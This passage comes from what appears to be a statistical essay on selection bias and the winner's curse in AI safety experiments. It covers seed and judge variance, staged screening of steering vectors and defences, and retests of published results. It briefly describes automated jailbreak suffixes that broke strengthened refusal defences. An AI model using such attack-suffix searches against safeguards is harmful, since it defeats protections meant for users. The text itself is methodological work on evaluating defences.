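Averaging three base models, each with one post-training seed, cut the error to 2.0 points. If the 32-to-19 split also applies to these points, using three post-training seeds on one base model would cut the error only to about 3.0, and even unlimited post-training seeds would leave an error of 2.7. Most published checks on fine-tuned defences use several seeds on one base model, so they cannot measure the variation between base models.

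Some of the study's prompts used one of 91 standard templates, which can be ranked by success rate like the variants in a screen. Chang and colleagues found the template with the highest success rate on one model and checked whether it also ranked first on a second model. It did in 67% of model pairs when only the post-training seed changed, and in 27% when the pretraining seed changed. If the rankings were unrelated, this would happen about 1% of the time.

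A change in the top-ranked item may matter little if the leading items are nearly tied, which is likely when each score rests on only 5 to 24 prompts. But when one item led another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the order still reversed in 2.2% of comparisons after a new post-training seed and in 25.3% after a new pretraining seed. Leads of more than 20 points reversed in 8.9% of comparisons after a new pretraining seed.

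Steering vectors and defences may carry over between base models better or worse than these templates do. If they behave similarly, a variant that wins a screen on one base model has won partly because it suits that model. That advantage is real for a team that will deploy the same model, but the result would mislead readers who expect the method to work equally well on other models.

Reusing the seed number doesn't remove this variation. Chang and colleagues pretrained one base model twice more from its original seed and compared which prompts each model refused. Refusals correlated at 0.985 between models built on the same base model, 0.81 between models from different seeds, and 0.84 between models from the repeated seed. Small differences in GPU arithmetic apparently build up until the repeated run differs nearly as much as one from a new seed.

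### Changing the judge

Chang and colleagues' automatic judge estimated the average non-refusal rate at 53%. After auditing its labels by hand, they lowered the estimate to 28%, because the judge had missed many refusals. If the judge errs equally on every variant, the ranking of the variants doesn't change. Selection goes wrong when the judge scores one variant too highly because of how it phrases its answers, since that variant keeps its advantage on every new seed and prompt.

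Messing measured how much judges affect scores on a safety benchmark, using 141 answers from four models and three judges. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score. Disagreements about particular answers added 16.7%, and differences in how the judges reacted to the wording of their instructions added 12.4%. Asking the same judge the same question again contributed under 0.5%, so repeated grading would hardly have helped. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each halved the standard error but required nine times as many gradings.

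In this application and one on political ideology, Messing found that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. The judge shares may be unusually high here, because 94% of the answers were rated safe and the variance came mostly from a few borderline cases. Messing's intervals are also meant to cover judges outside the panel. A team that commits to one judge in advance can leave out the error from the choice of judge, but its result then holds only for that judge.

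### When the differences dwarf the noise

Sometimes the noise hardly matters. In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) made six models safer by strengthening internal components that help detect harmful requests and refuse them. Most of their results come from single runs, but they repeated one test with five generation seeds. The test used 100 prompts with attack suffixes, text strings designed by automated search to make a model comply. The table gives the share of safe answers, with standard deviations across seeds.

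| Model | Original | Strengthened | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 80.2% ± 2.8 | 99.4% ± 0.8 | 19.2 |
| LLaMA2 | 55.8% ± 1.8 | 95.4% ± 1.4 | 39.6 |
| Mistral | 44.8% ± 4.8 | 95.0% ± 0.6 | 50.2 |
| Guanaco | 13.0% ± 2.7 | 53.8% ± 3.6 | 40.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 29.4% ± 3.2 | 93.4% ± 1.4 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3 | 55.6% ± 2.7 | 100.0% ± 0.0 | 44.4 |

These gains are too large for any plausible amount of seed noise to explain, so a single seed would have been enough to show that the method works against these prompts. But when Chu and colleagues searched for new attack suffixes against the strengthened models, the safe share fell 33 points to 62% for Mistral and 36 points to 18% for Guanaco. These are single runs, but the drops are many times the variation between seeds.

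Chavarro Polania (2026), in *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining*, makes the best case for small early screens. The study trains small language models for a few minutes each to compare settings such as depth, width and batch size. In one part, it ran six configurations for 2, 5 and 10 minutes, with five seeds at each length, for 90 runs in all. Training time explained 60% of the variance in final error, configuration 27%, their interaction 11% and the seed 0.4%, while 1.2% was unexplained. At every training time, all ten runs of the two worst configurations had higher final error than any of the ten runs of the two best.

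These percentages may not carry over to safety work. Chavarro Polania deliberately included the best and worst configurations from an earlier screen, which makes the differences between configurations look large. The test also measured how well the models predicted about 21 million tokens of text, so it had almost none of the noise of a test with 100 yes-or-no answers. Even so, the two best configurations from the screen did not consistently beat two intermediate ones. They won 78 of 100 pairings at 2 minutes, 62 at 5 minutes and 25 at 10 minutes.

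### When three seeds are enough

Three seeds are enough to compare variants when the true differences are large relative to the noise between seeds. In the running example, the true effects have a standard deviation of 3 points and the noise between single-seed scores has a standard deviation of 6, so true effects account for 43% of the variance in three-seed scores. To account for 90%, the true effects would need a standard deviation of 10.4 points, which is √3 (about 1.7) times the single-seed noise.

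Chu and colleagues' gains would pass easily with three seeds. Even with the largest standard deviations in their table, the standard error of a gain would be about 3.5 points, while the smallest gain is 19 points. Three seeds, or even one, will also be enough for a screen meant only to discard hopeless variants.

Three seeds are too few to rank variants that differ by a few points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that, with their noise of 4.4 points between seeds, they would need about 11 seeds per recipe for a 90% chance of detecting a 6.3-point difference, and about 40 for a 3.2-point difference. Three seeds also give a poor estimate of the noise, with a 95% interval around the 4.4 that runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

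Rare failures are another reason to run more seeds. In one set of three runs, two scored about 76, while the third scored 68.7 and often left out the requested answer line. If one training run in three fails like this, there is a 30% chance that three seeds will show no failures. If one in ten does, the chance is 73%. In either case, the method will look more reliable than it is when no failures appear.

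The seeds also have to vary what the claim generalizes over. For a steering vector that will run on one particular model, new sampling seeds and new prompts cover most of the relevant noise if the judge is sound. A training recipe needs new fine-tuning seeds, because users will train their own copies. A claim that a method works on models in general needs several base models, because even a hundred sampling seeds on one model don't measure how results vary between models.

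## How inflation passes from one stage to the next

Rerunning a variant on fresh seeds removes the inflation from the screen if the team has already settled on that variant. If the team instead reruns several of the best variants and again keeps the top one, that variant's new score is inflated too, though usually by less.

A variant's second-stage score is *y* = *t* + *e*′, where *t* is the same true effect as in the screen and *e*′ is new noise from the fresh seeds. The screen favoured variants with lucky noise *e*, but *e*′ is independent of *e*. Whichever variant the screen picked, its *e*′ still averages zero, so *y* is right on average. In *MUSE*, a method for designing experiments with several treatments, Xu, Qian and Gao (2025) likewise require an estimate to be right on average for each treatment that might win, because every later decision concerns the treatment that did win.

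The argument no longer holds once the team uses *y* to choose, because the variant with the highest *y* out of eight will tend to have a high *e*′.

### The running example with a useless vector

Suppose again that the steering vector does nothing at any layer or strength, so any effect the team reports is inflation. The best of 60 variants in the screen scores 8.0 points on average, as before. For the eight variants tested on 5 fresh seeds, the standard error is 2.68 points. The largest of eight noise terms averages 1.42 standard errors, so the best of these variants scores 1.42 × 2.68 = 3.8 points on average. The team doesn't use the last 10 seeds to choose a variant, so the score on those seeds averages zero.

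The team might prefer to pool the first two stages, since 8 seeds are better than 5. If it picks and reports the variant with the best average over all 8 seeds, the calculation (treating the pooled averages as normally distributed) goes like this:

1. The eight highest of 60 noise terms average 1.58 standard errors, so the shortlisted variants have screening scores of 1.58 × 3.46 = 5.5 points on average.
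2. The screening seeds are 3 of the 8, so they lift the pooled averages by 3/8 × 5.5 = 2.1 points.
3. The pooled averages also differ from one another. The fresh seeds contribute a standard deviation of 5/8 × 2.68 = 1.68 points. The screening scores of the eight lie close together, with a standard deviation of about 1.5, and contribute 3/8 × 1.5 = 0.57. Together that makes √(1.68² + 0.57²) = 1.77.
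4. The best of the eight is therefore another 1.42 × 1.77 = 2.5 points higher, which brings the total to 4.6.

If the team chooses on the 5 fresh seeds alone and pools only for the report, the figure is 3/8 × 5.5 + 5/8 × 3.8, or 4.4 points.

| Figure reported for the winner | Seeds | Inflation in points |
|---|---|---|
| Best variant in the screen | 3 | 8.0 |
| Best of eight, fresh second-stage seeds | 5 | 3.8 |
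| Best of eight, first two stages pooled | 8 | 4.6 |
| All three stages pooled | 18 | 2.0 |
| Final test alone | 10 | 0 |

*Adjusting for treatment selection in phase II/III clinical trials* (Khan, Kimani and colleagues, 2022) gives the general rule that when the later stage involves no selection, the inflation in the pooled estimate equals the inflation in the early data multiplied by the early data's share of the total information. New data therefore reduce the inflation but never fully remove it. This is why the 2.0 in the fourth row is 8/18 of 4.6.

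Selecting later inflates the pooled average more, because the screening score is less inflated but makes up a larger share of the data. Suppose the team picks the best of the 60 variants partway through and gives only that one the rest of its 8 seeds. If it chooses after 3 seeds, the winner's screening score is 8.0 points too high and the pooled average is 3.0 points too high. If it chooses after 6, the screening score is only 5.7 points too high, but it makes up three quarters of the data, so the pooled average is 4.3 points too high. *Estimation after subpopulation selection in adaptive seamless trials* reports the same pattern for trials that select a group of patients. When the variants are equally good, the pooled bias follows a square-root law that de la Pena and colleagues proved, under which the first quarter of the data produces half of the total bias.

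Pooling does less harm when the variants really differ. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of the eight variants scores about 8.2 points on its fresh seeds, of which 5.4 are real and 2.8 are luck. Choosing and reporting on the pooled 8 seeds also inflates the score by about 2.8 points, because the extra seeds reduce the noise enough to offset the luck they add. Only the final 10 seeds still give the correct average of 5.4 points.

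### Reporting the final test only when it looks good

Even the final test loses its accuracy if the team publishes it only when the result is good. For example, the team might set the pass rule at a drop in attack success rate of at least 3 points on the last 10 seeds, where the standard error is 1.9 points, and leave smaller drops unpublished.

| True effect | Chance of passing | Average published effect | Inflation |
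|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 50% | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 94% | 6.2 | 0.2 |

A useless vector rarely gets through, but when it does, its published effect is as inflated as that of the best of eight in the second stage. *Unbiased estimation of odds ratios* (Bowden and Dudbridge, 2009), a study of genetic associations, calls this inflation significance bias and distinguishes it from ranking bias, which comes from picking the top of a list and can affect the same search.

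Requiring an intervention to pass two tests doesn't make its published estimates less inflated. Bauer, Koenig and colleagues (2009), in *Selection and bias*, calculated the bias from a common rule in drug regulation, under which a new therapy needs two separate trials that both show an effect. In the running example, a useless vector would pass two such tests only about 0.3% of the time, so the rule does protect against accepting useless vectors. But when one did pass, each of its two published results would still average 3.8 points, because luck in one test doesn't affect the other. The final figure avoids this inflation if it is published whatever it turns out to be.

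### Trials that drop their losers

Clinical researchers have run screens of this kind for decades. In a drop-the-losers trial, they first divide patients among several treatments and a control. At an interim analysis, they drop the worst treatments by a rule fixed in advance, and new patients join only the remaining groups. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* (Robertson, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues, 2022) explains that the usual average over all patients overestimates the effects of the treatments that continue. It also repeats the rule of thumb "the better the selection, the worse the bias" from earlier work. As in a single screen, the bias tends to be largest when all treatments are equally good.

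Graf, Gutjahr and Brannath (2015), in *Precision of maximum likelihood estimation in adaptive designs*, quantify the worst case. When six treatments are equally good and the one with the best first-stage result continues, the pooled estimate is too high by an average of 0.90 first-stage standard errors if no further patients join. The bias falls to 0.60 if the second stage is half as large as the first, and to 0.45 if the two are the same size. The largest of six independent noise terms would average 1.27 standard errors. The bias here is smaller because all six treatments share one control group, so chance variation in that group shifts all six estimates equally.

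Trials pool patients from both stages to avoid wasting data. *Black-box Selective Inference via Bootstrapping* (2022) describes the alternative, sample splitting, which uses only the second-stage patients and wastes the first-stage ones. Robertson and colleagues go further and call it potentially unethical to discard patients' data. Discarding seeds in a safety experiment raises no such ethical concern, and ten new runs of a steered model usually take little compute, so the argument for pooling is much weaker there. It is somewhat stronger when every seed means fine-tuning a large model again. Statisticians have also found ways to combine both stages without bias, but few trials use them. Robertson and colleagues reviewed 22 trials with several treatments and several stages, and only two reported an adjusted estimate.

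Selecting on one outcome can also inflate others. Robertson and colleagues quote American drug regulators, who warn that the bias extends to any outcome correlated with the main one. If a team picks a variant by its attack success rate and then uses the same answers to score how severe the harmful ones were, the same luck makes both results look better, so the team needs fresh answers to measure both.

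Trials that select on an early stand-in for the final outcome have less bias in their estimates of that outcome than trials that select on the outcome itself. The weaker the correlation between the stand-in and the final outcome, the smaller the bias. Hundia and colleagues' method of shortlisting layers without running the steered model should reduce bias in the same way.

### Two-stage genetics

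Genome-wide studies have a far higher proportion of candidates with no effect. They test hundreds of thousands of genetic markers, positions in the DNA where people differ, and nearly all are unrelated to the disease. Testing every marker in every participant used to be very expensive, so geneticists tested all the markers in part of the sample and only the promising ones in the rest. *Methodological Issues in Multistage Genome-Wide Association Studies* (Thomas, Casey and colleagues, 2009) describes a design in which the first stage uses 30% of the participants and passes about 1,850 of 500,000 markers. The whole study costs 40% as much as a one-stage study with the same power.

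Geneticists then disagreed about how to analyse the second stage. The standard practice was to treat it as a replication and analyse its data alone. *Joint analysis is more efficient than replication-based analysis* (2006) showed that pooling the data from both stages almost always detects more true associations, even though the pooled test needs a stricter threshold. Pooling uses the strength of the first-stage result, whereas the replication approach uses only the fact that the marker passed the first stage.

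Detecting an effect and measuring it are different tasks, so this is consistent with the case for fresh data. A pooled test with a suitably strict threshold can show that a marker matters even when the pooled estimate of its effect is too large. Thomas and colleagues therefore insist that the two-stage design is only a cheaper way to make discoveries, and that an independent study must follow. A safety paper that calls its shortlist stage a "replication" makes the mistake they had in mind, which is to treat part of the discovery process as independent confirmation.

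Bowden and Dudbridge reanalysed two searches for disease markers that had follow-up data. They measured effects as odds ratios, where 1 means the marker makes no difference to the odds of disease. For type 1 diabetes, all ten markers had a higher odds ratio in the initial scan than in the follow-up. One fell from 1.33 to 1.00, but its pooled estimate was 1.10, so pooling left an apparent effect where the follow-up data showed none. For Crohn's disease, the follow-up sample was smaller than the initial one, and the initial data had more weight in the pooled estimate. The top marker fell from 1.55 to 1.16, and its pooled estimate was 1.39.

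Two of the eleven Crohn's markers had higher odds ratios in the follow-up than in the scan. The winner's curse is an average effect, so the estimate for a single selected marker can still rise in the follow-up. Bowden and Dudbridge attribute the two increases to ordinary sampling variation.

### Good variants lost in the screen

The variants that a screen drops have scores that are too low on average, just as the ones it selects have scores that are too high. *Estimation in multi‐arm two‐stage trials with treatment selection and time‐to‐event endpoint* gives a formula in which the underestimate equals the overestimate after selection multiplied by the odds of being selected. In the running example with a useless vector, the eight shortlisted variants score 5.5 points too high and the odds of selection are 8 to 52, so the other 52 score 0.8 points too low.

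That error is small for each variant, but it can make the team miss the best one. If true effects again have a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of the 60 variants has a true effect of about 7 points. By a normal approximation, it reaches the top eight of the screen only about 70% of the time. If the team kept three variants instead of eight, the best one would survive less than half the time. Keeping 20 would raise its chance to about 90%, but would require 100 second-stage runs instead of 40. Thomas and colleagues similarly warn geneticists that the true signal may not rank anywhere near the top.

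Losing the best variant matters less if others are nearly as good. The second-stage winner has a true effect of 5.4 points on average, 1.6 below the best variant on the list, and finding it takes 220 runs. Spreading those runs evenly over all 60 variants would yield a winner with a true effect of about 4.8 points. Running each variant ten times, for a total of 600 runs, would yield 5.9. Staged screening is therefore a good way to find a good variant.

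Finding the winner and measuring it do compete for the same budget. For two treatments, Xu and colleagues measure the error as the squared distance between the winner's estimated effect and the true effect of the better treatment. With an estimate that is right on average for whichever treatment wins, this splits into two parts:

average squared error = (gap between the treatments)² × (chance of choosing the worse one) + variance of the winner's estimate

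Splitting runs between both treatments makes a wrong choice less likely, while adding runs on the eventual winner reduces the variance of its estimate. The hypothetical team uses 220 runs to choose a vector and 10 to measure it. That is enough to find a good vector, but it leaves a standard error of 1.9 points on the figure that readers will remember.

### Successive halving

*Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Karnin, Koren and Somekh, 2013) presents successive halving, an algorithm for staged screening. A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts, and the task is to find the best machine with a fixed number of pulls. The algorithm divides the pulls equally among several rounds. In each round it plays all remaining machines equally often and drops the worse-performing half, so each survivor gets about twice as many pulls in the next round.

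With 60 variants and up to 60 runs per round, the search would go as follows.

| Round | Variants | Seeds per variant | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| 2 | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| 3 | 15 | 4 | 60 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | 56 |
| 5 | 4 | 15 | 60 |
| 6 | 2 | 30 | 60 |

If the vector has no effect and the team ranks the variants on each round's own seeds, the winner's last 30 seeds overstate its effect by 0.56 × 6/√30, or 0.6 points. This is far less than the 3.8 points from picking the best of eight variants on 5 seeds each, because the last round compares only two variants and runs many seeds on each. Pooling the winner's 59 seeds from all six rounds raises the inflation to about 1.1 points. The search takes 356 runs, and its first round, with a single seed per variant, would eliminate the best variant about one time in eight if the true effects had a standard deviation of 3 points.

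The theory behind the algorithm concerns only the choice. Lalitha, Kalantari and colleagues (2023), in *Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances*, prove a bound that, for equally noisy variants, becomes

chance of missing the best ≤ 2 log₂*K* · exp(−*n*Δ² / (4*K*σ² log₂*K*))

where *K* is the number of variants, *n* the total number of runs, σ the standard deviation of a single run and Δ the lead of the best variant over the second best. It is a worst-case bound, and a loose one. With 64 variants, a lead of 6 points and the usual noise of 6, it takes about 8,400 runs to push the bound down to 5%, although a real search would succeed with far fewer.

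The formula doesn't include the winner's measured score, so a team could satisfy the guarantee and still publish an inflated effect. When the leading variants are tied, Δ is zero and the guarantee is empty. Missing the best variant then does no harm, but the winner's score is still inflated.

Halving works best when all variants are equally noisy. Lalitha and colleagues adapt it to unequal noise by assigning runs to each variant in proportion to its variance, so that all the averages in a round are equally precise. This also removes the advantage noisier variants have in reaching the top of a list.

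Machine learning researchers mostly know successive halving from *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Jamieson and Talwalkar, 2015), which used it to stop unpromising training runs early. Surviving runs resume from where they left off, so each round's result builds on the earlier ones. Similarly, a team that ranks variants by their running average over seeds carries early luck from round to round.

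Early stopping can also discard training recipes that start slowly and finish well, and more seeds can't fix this. Jamieson and Talwalkar prove that the algorithm returns the best setting if the budget is large enough, but the budget needed depends on how fast the runs settle down, which nobody knows beforehand. In their setting, nobody can verify even afterwards that the winner is close to the best. Among Chavarro Polania's small language models, the early leaders did fall behind with longer training.

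### Where model evaluation breaks the assumptions

Zero inflation in the final test depends on its noise being independent of everything the team used to choose a setting. Reusing prompts violates this condition. Suppose the steering vector has no average effect over all harmful requests, but the team uses the same 100 prompts in all three stages. Each of the 60 settings does slightly better or worse on those prompts by chance, with a standard deviation of 3 points, in addition to the usual seed noise of 6 points.

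The lucky fit carries over to fresh seeds, so the search is mathematically the same as the earlier one with real differences of 3 points. The final test on 10 fresh seeds will therefore show an average drop of 5.4 points for a vector that does nothing. Testing on new prompts would bring the average back to zero.

Clinical trials that measure time until an event, such as a relapse, have a similar problem. Patients who joined in the first stage and have had no event yet stay under observation in the second, so they contribute data to both. Khan and colleagues address this by fixing in advance how long to follow these patients, and they describe the resulting independence between stages as approximate. A safety team can usually avoid the overlap by writing or sampling new prompts for the second stage.

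Revising a variant between stages causes a different problem. A team that sees its best steering vector produce some garbled answers will naturally lower the strength or rewrite the training pairs before the next stage. The results from the screening seeds then apply only to the old variant, so pooling them with the new results makes little sense. If the team tries four revisions and keeps the best, it has also run a new screen inside the second stage. Similarly, Thomas and colleagues hold that any association found among markers that enter a genetic study at the second stage needs a separate, further confirmation.

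Informal decisions also make the inflation impossible to calculate. The 3.8 and 4.6 points above follow from a fixed rule of testing eight variants with five seeds and keeping the best. Bauer and colleagues stress that the bias can be quantified only when researchers set such rules in advance. Without them, researchers can only calculate the worst case. For six treatments and a second stage the same size as the first, Graf and colleagues found a maximum bias of 0.45 first-stage standard errors. The maximum rises to 0.59 when researchers may enlarge the second stage after seeing the first results, separately for the treatment and the control.

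The later stage may also measure something different from the earlier one. Teams often screen on a small model with a cheap judge and confirm on a larger model with a better one. A drop in the effect could then come from the winner's curse or from the change of model. In genetics, *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability* compared published genome-wide results with their follow-ups and found that, after correction for the curse, the results replicated about as often as their statistical power predicted. The exceptions were papers with misreported sample sizes or with follow-ups in people of a different continental ancestry. A safety team that changes models between stages should also test the selected intervention on the original model with fresh seeds and prompts, so that it can distinguish the winner's curse from a failure to transfer.

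## What became of screening winners when they were tested again

Research teams rarely publish both a variant's winning score in a screen and its score in a later test. We can use the few published pairs to check whether drops of the predicted size occur and what else changes between the two tests. But the teams that publish both scores are probably more careful than most, so we can't use their results to estimate how much a typical winner's score drops.

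The fullest record comes from a study of coding agents rather than safety. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, Nguyen (2026) tried to improve an agent that uses a small language model to fix reported problems in Python projects. The score is the share of runs in which the agent's fix passes hidden tests. The study used the same procedure as a safety search, a screen followed by a confirmation.

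### Three leads on new tasks

Nguyen ran three programmes in which AI agents built the variants and ran the experiments. The first compared five variants, four with changed prompts and one with a different limit on the model's thinking. The second compared two ways of editing files, and the third compared two ways of adding a helper agent. Each screen ran every variant and the unchanged agent twice on the same 48 tasks, for 96 runs each. Each programme then tested the variant with the most solved runs against the unchanged agent on new tasks, with four runs per task and a pass rule fixed in advance.

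| What changed | Variants | Solved in the screen, unchanged agent | Solved in the screen, leader | Lead in points | New tasks | Gain on new tasks in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt or thinking limit | 5 | 19 of 96 | 25 of 96 | +6.2 | 72 | −0.35 |
| File editing | 2 | 21 of 96 | 22 of 96 | +1.0 | 128 | −0.39 |
| Helper agent | 2 | 20 of 96 | 25 of 96 | +5.2 | 128 | +4.10 |

When the three candidates were tested again, two lost their lead and the third kept most of its lead. Their average lead in screening was 4.2 points, but their average gain in the new test was 1.1. None of them passed, which required a gain of at least 3.45 points and a p-value (the chance that a useless change would do at least as well) of at most 0.025.

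Agents that did best in even smaller tests had also fallen behind when tested again. Before the second screen, Nguyen tried four builds on 15 tasks to find defects. The best build solved 7 of the 15, but in the screen it solved 18 runs and the unchanged agent solved 21. In earlier work with a larger model, one agent led another by 20 to 17 on 30 tasks, then trailed it by 19 to 20 on 40 new ones. Another agent's lead of 20 to 16 became a deficit of 21 to 22. Nguyen had revised both leading agents between the tests, so these were not clean repeats.

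### How large a lead luck can produce

The unchanged agent ran in all three screens, which gave Nguyen six runs per task. From these, Nguyen estimated that a score based on 96 runs has a standard deviation of 2.1 points. The largest of five independent noise terms averages 1.16 standard deviations, so the best of five variants that change nothing should lead by about 2.4 points, and the best of two by 1.2.

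If no variant differed from the unchanged agent, the chances of leads at least as large as the three observed would be 9%, 59% and 10%. The first and third are therefore weak evidence of a real improvement, and the second is no evidence of one.

All five variants beat the unchanged agent in the first screen, but this is weaker evidence than five independent leads would be, because every lead was measured against the same baseline score. That score, 19, was the lowest of the agent's three. Against the agent's average of 20, each lead would have been about one point smaller. The hypothetical team with the steering vector avoids this problem only because it knows its baseline exactly. A team that runs the unsteered model on just 3 seeds can easily get a baseline so low that most of its variants seem to work.

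The figures of 2.4 and 1.2 points cover only run-to-run noise. Leaders can also score well because the chosen tasks happen to suit them. This could easily have happened in Nguyen's screens, because the unchanged agent never solved 34 of the 48 tasks, so most of the signal came from the other 14. We should therefore expect leaders to lose somewhat more than 2.4 or 1.2 points when the tasks change.

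The actual losses were 6.6, 1.4 and 1.1 points. Only the first is much larger than calculated. The difference between two variants in the screen has a standard deviation of 2.9 points, so three losses are far too few to test the calculation.

Nguyen also calculated how much data it would take to rank the variants properly. Cutting the noise in a difference from 2.9 points to about 1 would need roughly nine times the data, or about 830 runs per variant, which is more than the 512 runs per agent in the largest confirmations. For the hypothetical safety team, the same precision would take 72 seeds per variant, or 4,320 runs instead of 180. Nguyen concludes that a screen should stay small and be used to remove broken builds, with most of the effort going into confirmations.

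Screening on more items reduces the overstatement. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), choosing prompts on 256 items instead of 16 reduced it by roughly 15 points on one task and 10 on another.

### Why a clear gain still failed

On the new tasks, the helper agent succeeded in 118 of 512 runs and the unchanged agent in 97, a gain of 4.10 percentage points. Run-to-run noise in this difference has a standard deviation of 1.44 points, so the gain is 2.9 standard deviations. The noise is low because most tasks turn out the same way every time. Of the 128 tasks, the unchanged agent solved 83 in none of eight runs and 10 in all eight. The two agents very probably do differ on these tasks, but the evidence is weaker when the comparison uses the unchanged agent's earlier session. The unchanged agent succeeded in 103 runs in that session, which reduces the gain to 2.0 standard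 deviations.

The pass rule required evidence that the gain would also appear in other software projects. The 128 tasks come from 19 code repositories, and tasks from the same repository tend to succeed or fail together, so the test counts repositories rather than individual runs as independent evidence. Results improved in nine repositories, worsened in six and did not change in four. Three repositories, with 27 of the tasks, accounted for the equivalent of 4.25 of the net gain of 5.25 solved tasks. On the other 101 tasks, the helper agent's advantage was about 1 percentage point. A new set of repositories might contain none like those three, and the test gave a p-value of 0.04, above the limit of 0.025.

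This doesn't show that the helper agent is useless, because Nguyen had estimated in advance that a test of this size would detect a true gain of the required size only about half the time. But there is also reason to distrust the result, because it is the best of three confirmations, and singling it out for that reason is another selection. Nguyen had also used the same 128 tasks for the second confirmation and built the helper agent after learning that result.

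Similarly, testing a defence on 200 jailbreak prompts from five families may show beyond doubt that it works against those families, but it provides only five cases for judging whether the defence works against new ones.

### A selection rule on new datasets

Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested a rule for choosing the settings used to train image classifiers. The classifiers must work on a kind of image missing from their training data, such as pictures from a new camera location. The usual method picks whichever of 64 settings scores best on held-out images of the kinds in the training data. Zaveri's rule keeps the best 16 by that score, leaves out one of those kinds at a time during training, tests on the kind left out, and picks the setting with the best and most consistent results.

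Zaveri designed the rule after seeing the outcomes on eight tasks from two datasets, then froze it and applied it to 14 tasks from two other datasets. It beat the usual method by an average of 0.097 percentage points (95% interval −0.685 to +0.960), doing better on five tasks and worse on nine. The setting it chose scored better than the usual method's on the rule's own criterion in all 14 tasks, so the criterion poorly predicted performance on the new images.

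However, a later average over all four datasets implies that the rule gained only about 0.08 points on the two datasets used to develop it, so it had little gain to lose. Another of Zaveri's analyses comes closer to a test of the winner's curse. Zaveri picked the best of ten rules, including the usual method, on three datasets and scored it on the fourth, repeating this for each dataset. Because the usual method was one of the ten and counts as zero, the winner could never average below zero on the three datasets used to pick it. On the fourth, the winners lost 0.4 points on average, mostly because of a loss of 1.9 points on one dataset. Zaveri had already seen all four datasets, so this is only a rough check.

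Which setting did better often depended on the training seed, so in most tasks a team that ran only one seed could have reached either conclusion. In 11 of the 14 tasks, the setting picked by the frozen rule beat the usual choice on some of five seeds and lost on others. For another of the ten rules, this happened in 10 of the 12 tasks where its choice differed from the usual one. If the settings were equally good and each seed were a coin toss, all five seeds would agree only one time in 16, so we would expect mixed results in about 13 of 14 tasks and 11 of 12. The observed counts are slightly lower, which leaves room for real differences in a few tasks.

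### Gains in a model that nobody changed

A second test of a winner is easier to interpret if the team also knows how much an unchanged model appears to improve. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured this for self-improvement, in which a model trains on its own answers, by evaluating an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B in the same way as the trained versions. When the untrained model answered each of 200 mathematics problems once per evaluation, it seemed to learn 6 problems and forget 9 between two evaluations.

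They then examined a measure meant to detect new abilities. It counts how many problems the later model solves at least once, out of those the original model never solved in 128 attempts. The untrained model "gained" 7 of 25 problems this way through regression to the mean, since the original model had failed some of them by chance the first time.

All seven gains consisted of a single correct answer, so requiring two brought the false gains to zero in the one pair of evaluations used to check that requirement. Across 110 comparisons between evaluations of the untrained model, the requirement still counted 5.8% of eligible problems as gains. One self-trained model had scored 4.8% on the same measure, no better than the untrained model. Xu and colleagues calculate that measuring this false-gain rate reliably takes about nine evaluations of the untrained model, so four are too few.

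Training on answers that agreed with the model's own majority vote raised accuracy by 4.0 points on the first seed, but lowered it by 2.8 and 1.0 points when the training was repeated on two more seeds. A team that stopped after the first seed would have reported an improvement. Larger effects held up better. On a harder set of competition problems, training on a stronger model's answers raised accuracy by 13.0, 14.7 and 15.8 points on three seeds.

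The study's one safety measurement was the refusal rate on harmful prompts. Self-training appeared to lower it by 10 points on ten prompts. Three repeats with 50 prompts gave changes of −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points, and only the −11.5-point change was statistically significant. Xu and colleagues conclude only that any change is probably smaller than about 11 points, so a meaningful loss of safety is still possible.

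Similarly, Akram and colleagues ran one unchanged defence twice and got overall resilience scores of 72.0 and 81.0. If those runs had been two variants in a screen, one would have led by nine points even though the defence was the same.

### Steering and defence papers

Published pairs of screening and retest scores are even rarer for safety interventions. In most of these pairs, the two tests differed in more than their random seeds or shared some of their data.

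*Topological Steering* reports five repeat runs of its chosen configuration. Each run compared the steering direction with a simpler one on how well they separate the model's activations on harmful prompts from those on harmless prompts. The gains over the simpler direction ranged from 0.0075 to 0.0127, with a mean of 0.0092 and a standard deviation of 0.0022. All five were positive, so the advantage doesn't depend on one lucky seed, but it is tiny compared with the simpler direction's score of about 1.97 on the same model in a separate run.

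All five runs used new seeds but reused the same split of prompts. They were also part of the selection, because the researchers tested several leading configurations this way, dropped those whose average gain was too small, and chose among the rest. Even the average of 0.0092 may therefore be too high.

The paper does not separately report the chosen configuration's score from the earlier search, so readers cannot tell how much the gain shrank. It reports a "best" gain of 0.0127, which matches the highest of the five repeats and is 38% above their mean. The mean is a better estimate of the gain to expect.

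Choosing the best layer creates a similar problem in the comparison across models. For each of six models, the researchers measured the gain at 13 layers, kept the layer with the largest gain and took the six positive results as proof that the method works. If the true gain were zero at every layer and the noise were independent, the best of 13 would still be positive more than 99.9% of the time. The objection is weaker than this figure suggests because neighbouring layers share noise. The gain of 0.75 on Gemma 2 is also far too large to dismiss as a result of picking the best layer. The other five gains are between 0.001 and 0.018, and without a test on fresh prompts they are weak evidence.

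Better separation of activations did not make the model safer either. One automatic judge rated 51% of its answers to harmful prompts unsafe before steering and 69% after. The researchers chose the final configuration partly for the size of this increase and report no later test of it on other prompts, so the 18-point rise is probably somewhat too high.

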